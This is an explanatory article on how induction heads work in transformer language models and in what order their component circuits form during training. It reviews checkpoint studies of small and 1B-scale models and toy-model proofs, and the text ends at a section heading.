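# Formation order of induction heads: prerequisite circuits, timing and training data

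## What is an induction head, and what does it need in order to work?

An induction head is a small part of a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the induction head raises the probability that B comes next. A and B can be almost anything, including two strings that never appeared side by side in the training data. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first described such heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which found them in two-layer models. The name alludes to inductive reasoning, in this case the inference that whatever followed A last time will probably follow it again. Ordinary components of the model acquire this mechanism during ordinary training, without engineers building it in, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context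 Learning* (2025) points out.

Researchers have studied induction heads closely because, at least in small models, people can describe almost completely how these heads work. Induction heads also perform a simple kind of in-context learning, which means using information in the input to make a prediction without changing the model's weights.

In the textbook account, an induction head depends on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and records at each position what the preceding token was. The induction head is of little use without that record, which suggests that the previous-token head forms first in training, though whether that follows depends on exactly what each head contributes.

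### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, that reflects how likely the token is to come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

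Each position in the model's input has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Layers rarely erase information, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones. Different pieces of information can also lie along different directions of the same vector without interfering with each other.

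Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of the residual stream there. It compares the query at the current position $d$ with the key at each position $s$ up to $d$, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{d,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_d \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

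where $n$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position $d$. Elhage and colleagues stress that this splits cleanly in two. Queries and keys determine where information comes from; values and outputs determine what moves and what effect it has.

In the sequence A B ... A, an induction head at the second A should attend to B. The query can encode that the current token is A, but B's vector initially contains no information about A. Since an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, no query can pick out B for having followed A. The standard circuit therefore needs two heads in successive layers, so that the first can write A's identity into B's position before the second looks for it.

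### The circuit on a short sequence

An example input is a start marker followed by "Mina Okafor wrote that Mina", with each word treated as a single token. The correct next token is "Okafor". The weights below are made up, but a real head performs the same kind of arithmetic.

In the first layer, the previous-token head puts a weight of 0.9 on the preceding token and 0.1 on the current one, based only on their positions. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes how such a head writes a remapped version of the preceding token's encoding, so that "comes after Mina" lies along a different direction from "is Mina". This remapped copy works as a tag, and the tag on "Okafor" is now nine-tenths "Mina".

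The matching step happens in the second layer. The induction head's query at the last position encodes the current token, "Mina", and its keys come from the tags. Suppose that the score is five times the share of "Mina" in a position's tag (the start marker, with nothing before it, simply tags itself):

| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Weight from the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.01 |
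| 1 | Mina | 0.9 start marker, 0.1 Mina | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Okafor | 0.9 Mina, 0.1 Okafor | 4.5 | 0.93 |
| 3 | wrote | 0.9 Okafor, 0.1 wrote | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | that | 0.9 wrote, 0.1 that | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Mina | 0.9 that, 0.1 Mina | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The last step is copying. The value at position 2 contains the token there, "Okafor", but not the tag. If the output matrix raises the logit of an attended token by six times its attention weight, "Okafor" gains 5.6, "Mina" gains a total of 0.2 from its two positions, and "wrote" and "that" gain 0.06 each. The gain of 5.6 multiplies the odds of "Okafor", relative to a word that does not occur in the sequence, by about 270.

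Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head builds its keys from the output of an earlier head. They explain that each key comes from the token one place back. A query for "Mina" therefore matches the key of the token after "Mina".

### Two definitions

Mechanistically, an induction head is the second of two composed heads. Elhage and colleagues checked this in the weights by looking at the eigenvalues of two matrices. Mostly positive eigenvalues in the matching matrix indicate that the head attends more to positions whose tag equals the current token. In the copying matrix, they indicate that attending to a token tends to raise that token's own logit. Every induction head in the small model they analyzed was strongly positive on both measures.

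This kind of weight analysis is much harder in large models, which also have other layers, called MLPs, between the attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Random tokens make this a hard test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

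The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the right place. Write $x_d$ for the token at position $d$, and $D$ for the set of positions whose token has occurred before. Then

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\ \ \sum_{\substack{s<d \\ x_{s-1}=x_d}} a_{d,s}$$

In the Mina sequence, only the token at the last position has occurred before, so the score is 0.93. Olsson and colleagues use blocks of 25 random tokens, repeat each block four times and average over ten examples. Their appendix describes the target as the token that "preceded" the current one in earlier repeats, but their main definition shows that they mean the one that followed. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, use the same target but divide by the attention from every position, including those with nothing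 to match. For a given sequence the two scores differ by a constant factor, so a threshold from one paper can't be applied directly in the other.

To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues compute how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the token it attends to, as a share of all the logit increases it causes among the tokens in the sample. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues instead divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The previous-token score is the average attention, on ordinary text, from each position to the one just before it.

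Researchers differ on whether the copying test is needed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both tests to every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and counts only the seven that pass both as induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone, arguing that nearly all heads copy to some degree. Elhage and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

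Still, the prefix-matching and copying scores measure different things. Olsson and colleagues report a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On natural text, it helps with translation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that produced them, found that a probe for matching alone did worse than one covering the whole head. A curve of prefix-matching scores over training therefore shows when the matching step formed, but the copying step may have formed earlier or later.

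### Passing the test by another route

The behavioural test measures where a head attends and what it outputs. Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the test does not distinguish between them.

One of them finds the earlier occurrence first and shifts by one position second, the reverse of the usual order. In the Mina sequence, a first-layer head could attend from the last "Mina" to the first and copy its position, "1", into the last position. The second-layer head would then add one and attend to position 2. Li and colleagues call the first-layer head a duplicate-token head and the arrangement Q-composition, because the earlier head supplies the query. No previous-token head is involved. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It works only in models that write positions into the residual stream, which their own models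 did not do. According to the explainer *Induction heads*, heads of this type seem to form less easily because they have to do arithmetic on positions.

A head can also pass the test with a simpler shortcut, attending a fixed distance back. If a block of 25 random tokens repeats exactly, the right place to attend is always 24 positions back, so a head that attended there regardless of content would score perfectly. A discussion under *1 layer induction heads and some research* raises this worry about periodic sequences. The author's answer is to look at attention patterns and knock-out experiments as well as scores. Varying the length of the block would also expose the shortcut.

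Induction heads may also do more than the minimal circuit requires. Some match on the last two or three tokens, using earlier heads that attend further back. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times, some induction heads prefer its latest successor and others its first. The formula above does not capture this difference because it sums over all the occurrences. The blog post *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that readers often confuse the two definitions, combining the two-head mechanism found in small models with the claims about in-context learning in large ones, and conclude that someone has worked out the mechanism in large models. The post also notes that even in a two-layer model, information reaches the induction heads along many more paths than the textbook one.

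The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees that the mechanism gets more complex with size, though it argues that the core principle holds. That seems fair, but researchers still have to show in each model that a given head depends on a previous-token head, and a high score is not enough to show this.

### What happens during training

The question of formation order goes back to an observation by Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training using checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). To measure in-context learning, they compared each model's loss (its average prediction error) on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A larger gap means the model gains more from the extra context.

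Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens by Olsson and colleagues' estimate, the gap jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times the probability, in the geometric average. In the same window, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared, and the loss curve showed a bump where the model briefly improved faster. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. Models with a single layer showed none of these changes.

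The models' predictions of individual tokens make the link between these events plausible. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better during the phase change at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". An induction head would produce both changes.

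Olsson and colleagues caution that the coincidence is a correlation and might have a common cause. Perhaps models first learn to chain layers together at this moment, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. The researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of their six larger models, compared with 200 for each small one. They also note that all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the runs that varied the dataset.

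The two head measurements plotted over training both concern the matching step, so neither shows separately when the previous-token head forms, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the order of formation.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) tracks both previous-token heads and induction heads on an artificial task. The model sees a series of random vectors, then a query that correlates with just one of them, and must use the vector that came right after that one to make its prediction. The pairings change from one example to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The previous-token and induction scores both stay near chance during an initial plateau, then rise sharply together as the loss drops. The paper also reports that previous-token heads always sit in an earlier layer than induction heads, which doesn't show that they form first. A model runs its layers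 in order when it processes a text, but training can adjust all of them at every step, so a head in layer 1 won't necessarily mature before one in layer 2.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

"The previous-token head is a prerequisite for the induction head" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Saying that an induction head needs a previous-token head can mean that the finished computation depends on it. In the Mina sequence, if the first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, as an untrained head roughly would, and everything else stays the same, the weight on "Okafor" falls from 0.93 to 0.18, while the first "Mina" gets 0.41. The circuit then favours "Mina Mina". Knock-out experiments can test this kind of claim in a trained model. They show a need for the function, which more than one head may perform. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*,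 Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found three previous-token heads in the first layer of a small transformer. Each was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

A part can also be necessary because other parts need it in order to learn. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the change would lower the loss. Suppose the copying step in the example multiplied by zero instead of six. Sharpening the previous-token head would still raise the attention weight on "Okafor" from 0.18 to 0.93, but no logit would change, so the induction circuit would not cause training to improve the previous-token head. With the multiplier at six, the same sharpening adds 4.5 to the logit of "Okafor".

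Singh and colleagues presume that neither head does much to lower the loss without the other. They divide the circuit into three subcircuits that can be learned separately (previous-token, matching and copying) and illustrate the interaction with a toy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}\,b_j^{*}\,c_k^{*} - a_i\,b_j\,c_k\right)^2$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the parts to be learned and the starred letters are their targets. The gradient for $a$ contains $b$ and $c$ as factors. If all three start small, they all grow slowly at first, until growth in each speeds up the others, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. Because the dependence is mutual, it does not by itself imply that any of the three is learned first.

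The parts of an induction circuit may also have other uses, which provide separate training signals. Elhage and colleagues found a head that attended to the present or previous token even in a one-layer model, which cannot contain a two-layer induction circuit. A previous-token head that appears early in training may therefore have formed for reasons unrelated to induction.

Finally, the word can simply mean earlier in time, so that the previous-token score starts to rise, or crosses some threshold, at an earlier checkpoint than the prefix-matching score does. Only measurements taken during training can show this, and which score comes first may depend on the threshold.

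A part that the finished computation needs does not have to form before the other parts. Suppose the copying step in the Mina example reaches full strength while the second-layer head still spreads its attention evenly over the six positions. "Mina" then gains 2 and each of the other three words gains 1. This prediction is crude, but it lowers the loss on any text in which words from the context tend to recur, so training can favor it before a previous-token head exists. If the matching step and the previous-token head develop afterwards, the model can end up with exactly the same weights as if the previous-token head had come first, and knocking out that head in the final model would then do the same damage in both cases.

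## In which order do the heads appear in trained language models?

Checkpoints can show which head formed first if there are enough of them. The most detailed study so far used a very small model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (an earlier version is titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3.4 million weights. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in 50,000 steps of roughly 100,000 tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and ran most of their analyses on every tenth checkpoint, so they could place a change to within about 10 million tokens.

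The researchers divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which estimates how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and they interpreted a low value as a simpler model. A stage ends where the coefficient flattens out. They then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens read by the end | Main change |
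|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Predictions come close to bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Positions become useful; common three- and four-token sequences improve |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Two second-layer heads start prefix matching; in-context learning improves |
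| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

Bigram statistics measure how often one token follows another, so a model that uses only these ignores everything before the current token. By step 900, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best that bigram statistics allow. The heads that matter for induction appeared later. With layers and heads numbered from zero, the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4 in the first layer, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7 in the second.

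This is the best evidence for the textbook order in a model trained on ordinary text, but the stages overlap more than the table shows. Some first-layer heads already attend a little more to the previous token during LM2, and the scores of 0:1 and 0:4 are still rising in LM4, while the induction heads form. During LM2, the future induction heads also begin to read from the same residual stream directions that the future previous-token heads write to, thousands of steps before showing the induction pattern. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a summary of the work, better reflects this overlap by saying that the model "starts forming" previous-token heads and then completes the induction circuit.

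### Following single heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same training run and computed the coefficient for individual heads and for particular kinds of text. They found that of the two induction heads, 1:7 formed first and 1:6 formed several thousand steps later.

Two measurements suggest that induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 form at different times. On computer code, the coefficient for 1:6 bends and peaks several thousand steps after the one for 1:7. The researchers also knocked out each head in turn by replacing its output with its average, and in-context learning improved at different times depending on which head was still working. The later head, 1:6, responds more to patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. The gap between the two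 heads is longer than LM3, the 2,000-step stage that supposedly separates previous-token heads from induction heads.

Knock-outs also make the previous-token heads harder to date. At step 8,500, when LM3 ends, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are still helping to predict short, common token sequences, and they take on their final role later. Removing them becomes more damaging during LM4, which is also when removing 1:7 starts to hurt. So the previous-token attention pattern appears before the induction heads do, but it becomes important for the model's predictions mostly as they form. This is roughly what one would expect if a previous-token head first forms for another purpose and the induction circuit then uses it.

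The appendix by Hoogland and colleagues defines prefix matching as attention to the earlier A instead of the B after it. That definition would pick out heads that find duplicates. It is probably a mistake, since Wang and colleagues identify the same two heads by their attention to B.

The number of heads varies between training runs of the same model that start from different random weights. Of four runs Wang and colleagues examined, two had a pair of previous-token heads and a pair of induction heads, and two had just one of each. They also report that some runs have no LM3 stage, whereas Hoogland and colleagues found all of the first four stages in each of five runs. LM3 is identified by a dip in the coefficient, which is sensitive to how the coefficient is estimated. Slightly different estimation settings moved the dip from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000 on some kinds of text. A missing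 stage therefore doesn't mean that the heads formed in a different order, and the heads' own scores are a more reliable guide to that order than the stage boundaries.

The circuit may also have more parts than those listed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) includes a fifth head, 0:5, which attends almost entirely to the current token. Wang, Baker and colleagues measure how strongly the loss on particular tokens responds to small changes in each head's weights, and look for heads whose responses vary together. In the first layer, 0:5 groups with the two previous-token heads, and the equivalent heads do the same in all four runs.

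Nobody has fully explained what this head does. The effect of ablating it starts to grow towards the end of LM2, peaks in LM4 and then declines. If the head is part of the induction circuit, then the textbook account leaves out one of the first parts to become important. But the evidence that it is part of the circuit is a correlation across tokens, which is weaker than showing that induction fails without it.

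### Does the model have to learn bigrams first?

This model learns bigrams long before it forms induction heads. This may be because bigrams are quicker to learn, rather than because they are a first step towards induction. A bigram prediction needs only a direct path from the current token's encoding to the output, without attention, and almost every position in a text provides a training signal for it. An induction circuit has several parts that are of little use to each other until all of them partly work.

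Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the standard induction circuit. It reached its best bigram score at the same checkpoint, step 900, so the timing of bigram learning doesn't depend on whether an induction circuit will form later. In the same paper, transformers trained on regression problems instead of text also began with the best prediction available without context. Transformers generally seem to learn the easy part first.

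The heads may still depend on bigram learning, which shapes the token encodings that the matching and copying steps have to read. Training the same model on text without useful bigram statistics would test this directly. The closest existing evidence comes from the artificial match-and-copy task of Gonon and colleagues, where both kinds of head formed without any bigrams to memorise. A bigram stage is therefore not necessary in general, although it might still help on natural text.

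Positional information is a better candidate for a real prerequisite. A head can't reliably attend to the previous token without information about its position. In the two-layer model, erasing the positional encodings had almost no effect until about step 900, but hurt predictions after that. Around the same step, the model began to get better at predicting three- and four-token sequences, where predicting the third token often requires the first as well as the second. Previous-token information was therefore useful to the model well before induction heads formed.

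That would explain why 0:1 and 0:4 start out predicting common sequences. It would also mean that the observed order depends partly on the data, because previous-token heads would be less likely to form early in a model trained on text with fewer such sequences. The tokenizer may matter too. This model has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which makes each bigram more frequent, and Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau after bigram learning more prominent.

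### Three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for the same heads in three much larger models with public checkpoints. Pythia 1B has about a billion weights and was trained on the Pile. OLMo 1B is about the same size but was trained on DCLM, a different collection of web text. OLMoE 1B-7B was also trained on DCLM, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token.

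Xu gave each model sequences of 256 mostly random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. Xu's selectivity score compares each head's attention to the relevant position with its attention elsewhere. A head counts as an induction head if its attention to the relevant position is at least 50 times the baseline. If the other 255 positions share the remaining attention evenly, a head can meet this threshold with only about 16 percent of its attention on the relevant position.

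The study has ten or fewer checkpoints per model, spaced further apart as training goes on. These are the milestones in tokens:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| At least 3 induction heads, each at 50× or more | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads, each at 30× or more | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
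| Last checkpoint before the induction milestone | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | none |

Pythia and OLMoE reach the induction and previous-token milestones together, while OLMo reaches the induction milestone first by a factor of five. These dates are hard to compare because the induction milestone requires three heads and the previous-token milestone requires thirty, though at a lower threshold. A single good previous-token head could serve several induction heads, so the date of the thirtieth is weak evidence of whether the first formed in time. The requirement also varies between models, since thirty heads are 23 percent of all the heads in Pythia but only 12 percent in OLMo.

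The more useful date would be that of the first strong previous-token head. Xu reproduces a graph of such dates from the methods paper behind the study, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which sets the bar for a previous-token head at 100 times the baseline. The graph marks the crossings without giving token counts, but the accompanying description puts both kinds of circuit within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training in every model. That is enough to narrow things down:

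- In Pythia, 2.1 percent of training is 6.3 billion tokens. A strong previous-token head, which Xu identifies as the sixth head of the fourth layer, was therefore present by the checkpoint at which the induction heads pass. It may have formed before them.
- In OLMo, 2.1 percent is 64 billion tokens, and the last checkpoint before that is at 52 billion. The first strong previous-token head thus came well before the milestone of 117 billion, and perhaps as early as 10 billion.
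- In OLMoE, at least thirty heads had passed the lower bar of 30× by the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Both kinds of head were already there, so the available checkpoints can't show which came first.

The OLMo result is therefore not a clean reversal of the textbook order. The results for the other two models also don't confirm that the heads form together. Pythia has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, a gap of about 5 billion. The small model of Hoogland and colleagues went through LM3 and LM4 in about 1.1 billion tokens. Pythia may well develop at a different pace, but a sequence of that length would fit into the gap several times.

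Even Pythia's first induction head dates from 0.5, 2 or 6 billion tokens, depending on the table. Xu's main set of checkpoints has the first such heads at 6 billion tokens because it skips a checkpoint at about 2 billion. Xu used that checkpoint in a separate check of how high heads score by chance, and it already contained a head with an induction score of 125×, far above the threshold. Another table in the paper implies that one of the three final induction heads passed the test at 0.5 billion tokens, which conflicts with the paper's own account of when the first heads appeared.

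### The heads change after they form

The set of induction heads changes during training, although researchers studying the order of formation usually assume that a head keeps its role once formed. Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint, rather than tracing the final induction heads back. He compared the first induction heads with the final ones using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the screening threshold was changed from 30× to 100×.

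Models can have a similar overlap between their early and final induction heads even if they gained and lost heads differently. In Pythia, two of the three final induction heads were present at 6 billion tokens, along with three others that later lost the pattern. The early and final sets therefore share two of six heads in total. One of the heads that lost the pattern had been nearly as strong as the best head in the model, at 164× against 172×. OLMo lost none of its early induction heads and gained new ones. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165× and 156× to 3× and 1×, while another rose from 25× to 165×.

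When Xu removed Pythia's three temporary induction heads at 6 billion tokens, accuracy on the artificial induction task fell by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same heads at the end of training had no measurable effect. By then they had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of content. OLMoE's two strongest early heads became duplicate detectors instead, and they continued to matter for induction.

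Some caution is warranted about the later figures because final accuracy on this task was only about 4 to 5 percent, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Xu therefore compared each knock-out with knock-outs of several random sets of heads from the same layers. Each model was also trained only once, so the particular heads that drop out would probably differ in another run, though some turnover appeared in all three models.

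The formation order is ambiguous because a model can have a working induction head long before its final induction heads appear. In Pythia, one of the three final induction heads was absent at 6 billion tokens. Dating the circuit by that head would suggest that induction formed late, even though the model had already been using other heads for it. In OLMo, the last of the final three met the threshold only at the final checkpoint, after 3 trillion tokens.

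Tracing the final heads back through training also tends to put previous-token heads first, even if the earliest working versions of both types appeared together. This is because the two dense models (those without experts) lost very few previous-token heads but gained induction heads late. The same bias matters for the two-layer model, where Hoogland and colleagues highlight heads by the role they eventually play. They do plot the other heads, but a temporary induction head would be easy to overlook. A claim about what has to come first depends on the earliest working heads, because those had to form with whatever was available at the time.

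### How thresholds and gaps can produce an order

Even with stable heads and frequent checkpoints, the order can depend on the score at which a head counts as formed. Suppose that a previous-token head's score rises steadily from zero at step 4,000 to 0.8 at step 16,000, while an induction head's score starts later and rises faster, from zero at step 9,000 to 0.9 at step 12,000. These numbers are made up, but the curves resemble those of the two-layer model, where previous-token attention grows over several stages and prefix matching grows mostly within one.

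| How to date a head | Previous-token head | Induction head | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score passes 0.2 | 7,000 | 9,700 | Previous-token first |
| Score passes 0.5 | 11,500 | 10,700 | Induction first |
| Score passes half its own maximum | 10,000 | 10,500 | Previous-token first, narrowly |
| Score passes 0.5, one checkpoint every 5,000 steps | 15,000 | 15,000 | Together |

All four rows describe the same two heads. The fair threshold isn't obvious either, because the scores measure different things. An induction head might work well with a previous-token head that gives only half its attention to the preceding token, provided the matching step is sharp enough to compensate. Using a threshold of 0.5 for both would then date the previous-token head too late. The methods paper behind Xu's study uses different thresholds, 100× for previous-token heads and 50× for induction heads,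 which makes a previous-token head more likely to look late.

A better rule would be based on when the previous-token head became good enough to support induction. Determining this requires an intervention at each checkpoint, such as knocking out the head and seeing whether the induction score falls. Attention patterns are only a rough substitute. Another paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), used the same procedure of choosing heads by their attention and then knocking them out, on four more complex tasks in the same three models. The procedure carried over from one model to the next, but the specific circuits it identified did not.

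The choice of measure can shift the estimated dates as much as the choice of threshold. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares several measures for the two-layer model. The overlap between what the previous-token heads write and what the induction heads read increases gradually from about step 2,000, whereas most of the change in prefix matching comes after step 8,500. Both are reasonable signs that an induction circuit is forming, so estimates of when it starts to form can differ by about 6,500 steps depending on which is used.

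Similarly, between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, the output of Pythia's strongest final induction head went from varying along about 3 directions to about 27, a sign that the head had begun to respond to the content of the text. Its induction score was still only 3.9× at 1.1 billion tokens. Xu found that the number of directions rose no later than the induction score in all ten final induction heads examined. An early rise in this number therefore does not reliably show when induction began, because the head may have been doing something else.

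Neither the small-model studies nor Xu's date the copying step separately, because they score only where heads attend and, in the small model, which heads read from which others. In proofs for simplified transformers, copying forms first and the previous-token step last, so checking this order in real language models would require dating the copying step separately.

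## Why can gradient descent learn the copying step first and the previous-token step last?

*Birth of a Transformer* and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* both report that in simplified transformers, copying forms first, matching second and the previous-token step last, the reverse of the textbook order. The finished circuit runs these steps in the opposite order when it processes text. The later steps in the circuit can form first because an untrained attention head spreads its attention roughly evenly and returns an average of the tokens so far, which contains a little of what those steps need.

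As the Mina example showed, copying lowers the loss slightly even under uniform attention. According to the two studies, matching can also start by lowering the loss, before any head attends to the previous token.

### Successors that change with every sequence

*Birth of a Transformer* trains small models on artificial sequences of characters. Most characters follow the bigram statistics of a small Shakespeare collection, with a vocabulary of 65. A few characters are triggers, and each trigger keeps the same successor throughout a sequence but gets a new one in the next sequence. For example, "b" might always follow "a" in one sequence but not in the next. A model can therefore memorise what usually follows an ordinary character, but it has to look up a trigger's successor in the context.

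After the first occurrence, a two-layer transformer predicted over 99 percent of these successors correctly when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and 95 percent when each sequence had its own triggers. A one-layer model predicted about 55 percent correctly.

To follow the learning more closely, the researchers froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. That left one trainable matrix for each step of the circuit, plus a feed-forward layer that could store the ordinary bigrams. They treat each matrix as an associative memory, meaning a store of paired vectors. A matrix that stores the pairs $(u_i, v_i)$ has the form

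$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying it by $u_j$ returns $v_j$ plus a little noise, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. For a working induction head, the three matrices should be:

$$W_O^2=\sum_k w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^{\top},\qquad W_K^2=\sum_k w_E(k)\,\big(\Phi_1 w_E(k)\big)^{\top},\qquad W_K^1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

Here $w_E(k)$ is the input vector of token $k$, $w_U(k)$ is the direction that raises its logit, $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$, and $\Phi_1$ is the remapping that turns a token into a tag. The output matrix $W_O^2$ copies by linking each attended token to its own logit. The second-layer key matrix $W_K^2$ matches by linking the tag for $k$ to a query for $k$. The first-layer key matrix $W_K^1$ links each position to the one before it.

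The researchers knew the target for each matrix, so they could test each one separately during training. Their recall score is the share of inputs for which the matrix returns the correct partner more strongly than any other. Tracking this score shows when the model learns to copy, which the checkpoint studies of language models did not date separately.

### Freezing one matrix at a time

In the main experiment, the researchers trained only on the successors of triggers, removed the feed-forward layer, and froze some of the matrices at their random starting values until iteration 300. Neither key matrix learned anything while the output matrix was frozen. When both key matrices were frozen instead, the output matrix still learned the right associations, but accuracy stayed poor because copying under uniform attention makes only crude predictions.

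The experiment shows the order in which the steps are learned, and also that the model needs the copying step to learn the attention patterns, at least on this task.

The evidence that matching forms before the previous-token step is weaker. The matching matrix learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the other way round, but training both together seemed to work better than freezing either one, possibly because improvements in one help the other. So matching can get ahead of the previous-token step, but the two don't form in cleanly separate stages. Freezing also only keeps a part from being learned, whereas in clamping the experimenter supplies the finished part from the start.

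A similar result exists for an older type of translation model, which combines a recurrent network with attention. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) froze the attention weights to be uniform and found that the model still learned which words translate to which, because those words occur in the same sentence pairs. They then compared these learned translations with the attention of a normally trained model. On three translation datasets, the word that the normal model attended to most was among the uniform-attention model's top 5 percent of candidates in 29 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 6 or 7 percent by chance.

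Snell and colleagues also removed the signal that uniform attention provides. They trained models to copy inputs that were all reorderings of the same 40 words, so the average of the input was always the same and carried no information about which word goes where. Some of the 20 training runs failed to learn the task, but the rest succeeded. When each input used 40 words out of a possible 60, every run succeeded. The signal from the average evidently helps a great deal, but it can't be strictly necessary, because some runs learned the task without it.

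### Three gradient steps

*Birth of a Transformer* also proves that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to build the induction head. The signal passes from the output matrix to the second-layer key matrix and then to the first-layer key matrix, with one step on each. The setting has a single trigger, and the loss counts only the prediction at the trigger's second occurrence.

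The first step works because the right answer is always somewhere in the context. The average context of sequences whose answer is "b" differs systematically from the average over all sequences only in containing more "b". A gradient step on the output matrix stores this difference, so that "b" in the context raises the logit of "b". The predictions are still close to random, because every other token in the context gets the same boost.

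Once copying works, attending more to the answer's position lowers the loss. The untrained first layer already provides a feement that the second step can use to distinguish this position. Its uniform attention gives each token so far a share of $1/t$ in the tag at position $t$. Tags before the trigger contain none of it, and the tag at the answer, right after the trigger, contains more of it than any later tag up to the trigger's return. If the answer is halfway through a sequence of length $L$, the trigger's share of its tag is about $2/L$, compared with an average of only about $0.7/L$ over all positions. From this difference, gradient descent learns to match the trigger with tags that contain it.

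After the second step, the model still predicts badly. Its second layer attends to nearly every token after the trigger's first occurrence, because all their tags contain some of the trigger. The loss would fall if the answer's tag contained more of the trigger and the other tags contained less. Attending one position back achieves both, so gradient descent builds the previous-token head in the third step.

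The theorem has two limits. It assumes the steps happen in this order, so it proves that the order works but not that gradient descent would follow it when all three matrices train at once. The proof also guarantees a clear matching signal only when the vocabulary is much larger than the square of the sequence length $L$, because the signal is of order $1/L$ and the bound on the noise is of order $L$ divided by the vocabulary size. The experiments were far from meeting this condition, with a vocabulary of 65 characters and sequences of 256. The researchers say that a more careful analysis could tighten the bound. The model still learned to match in the experiments, so the problem is probably a loose bound, not a wrong mechanism.

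### What slows each step down

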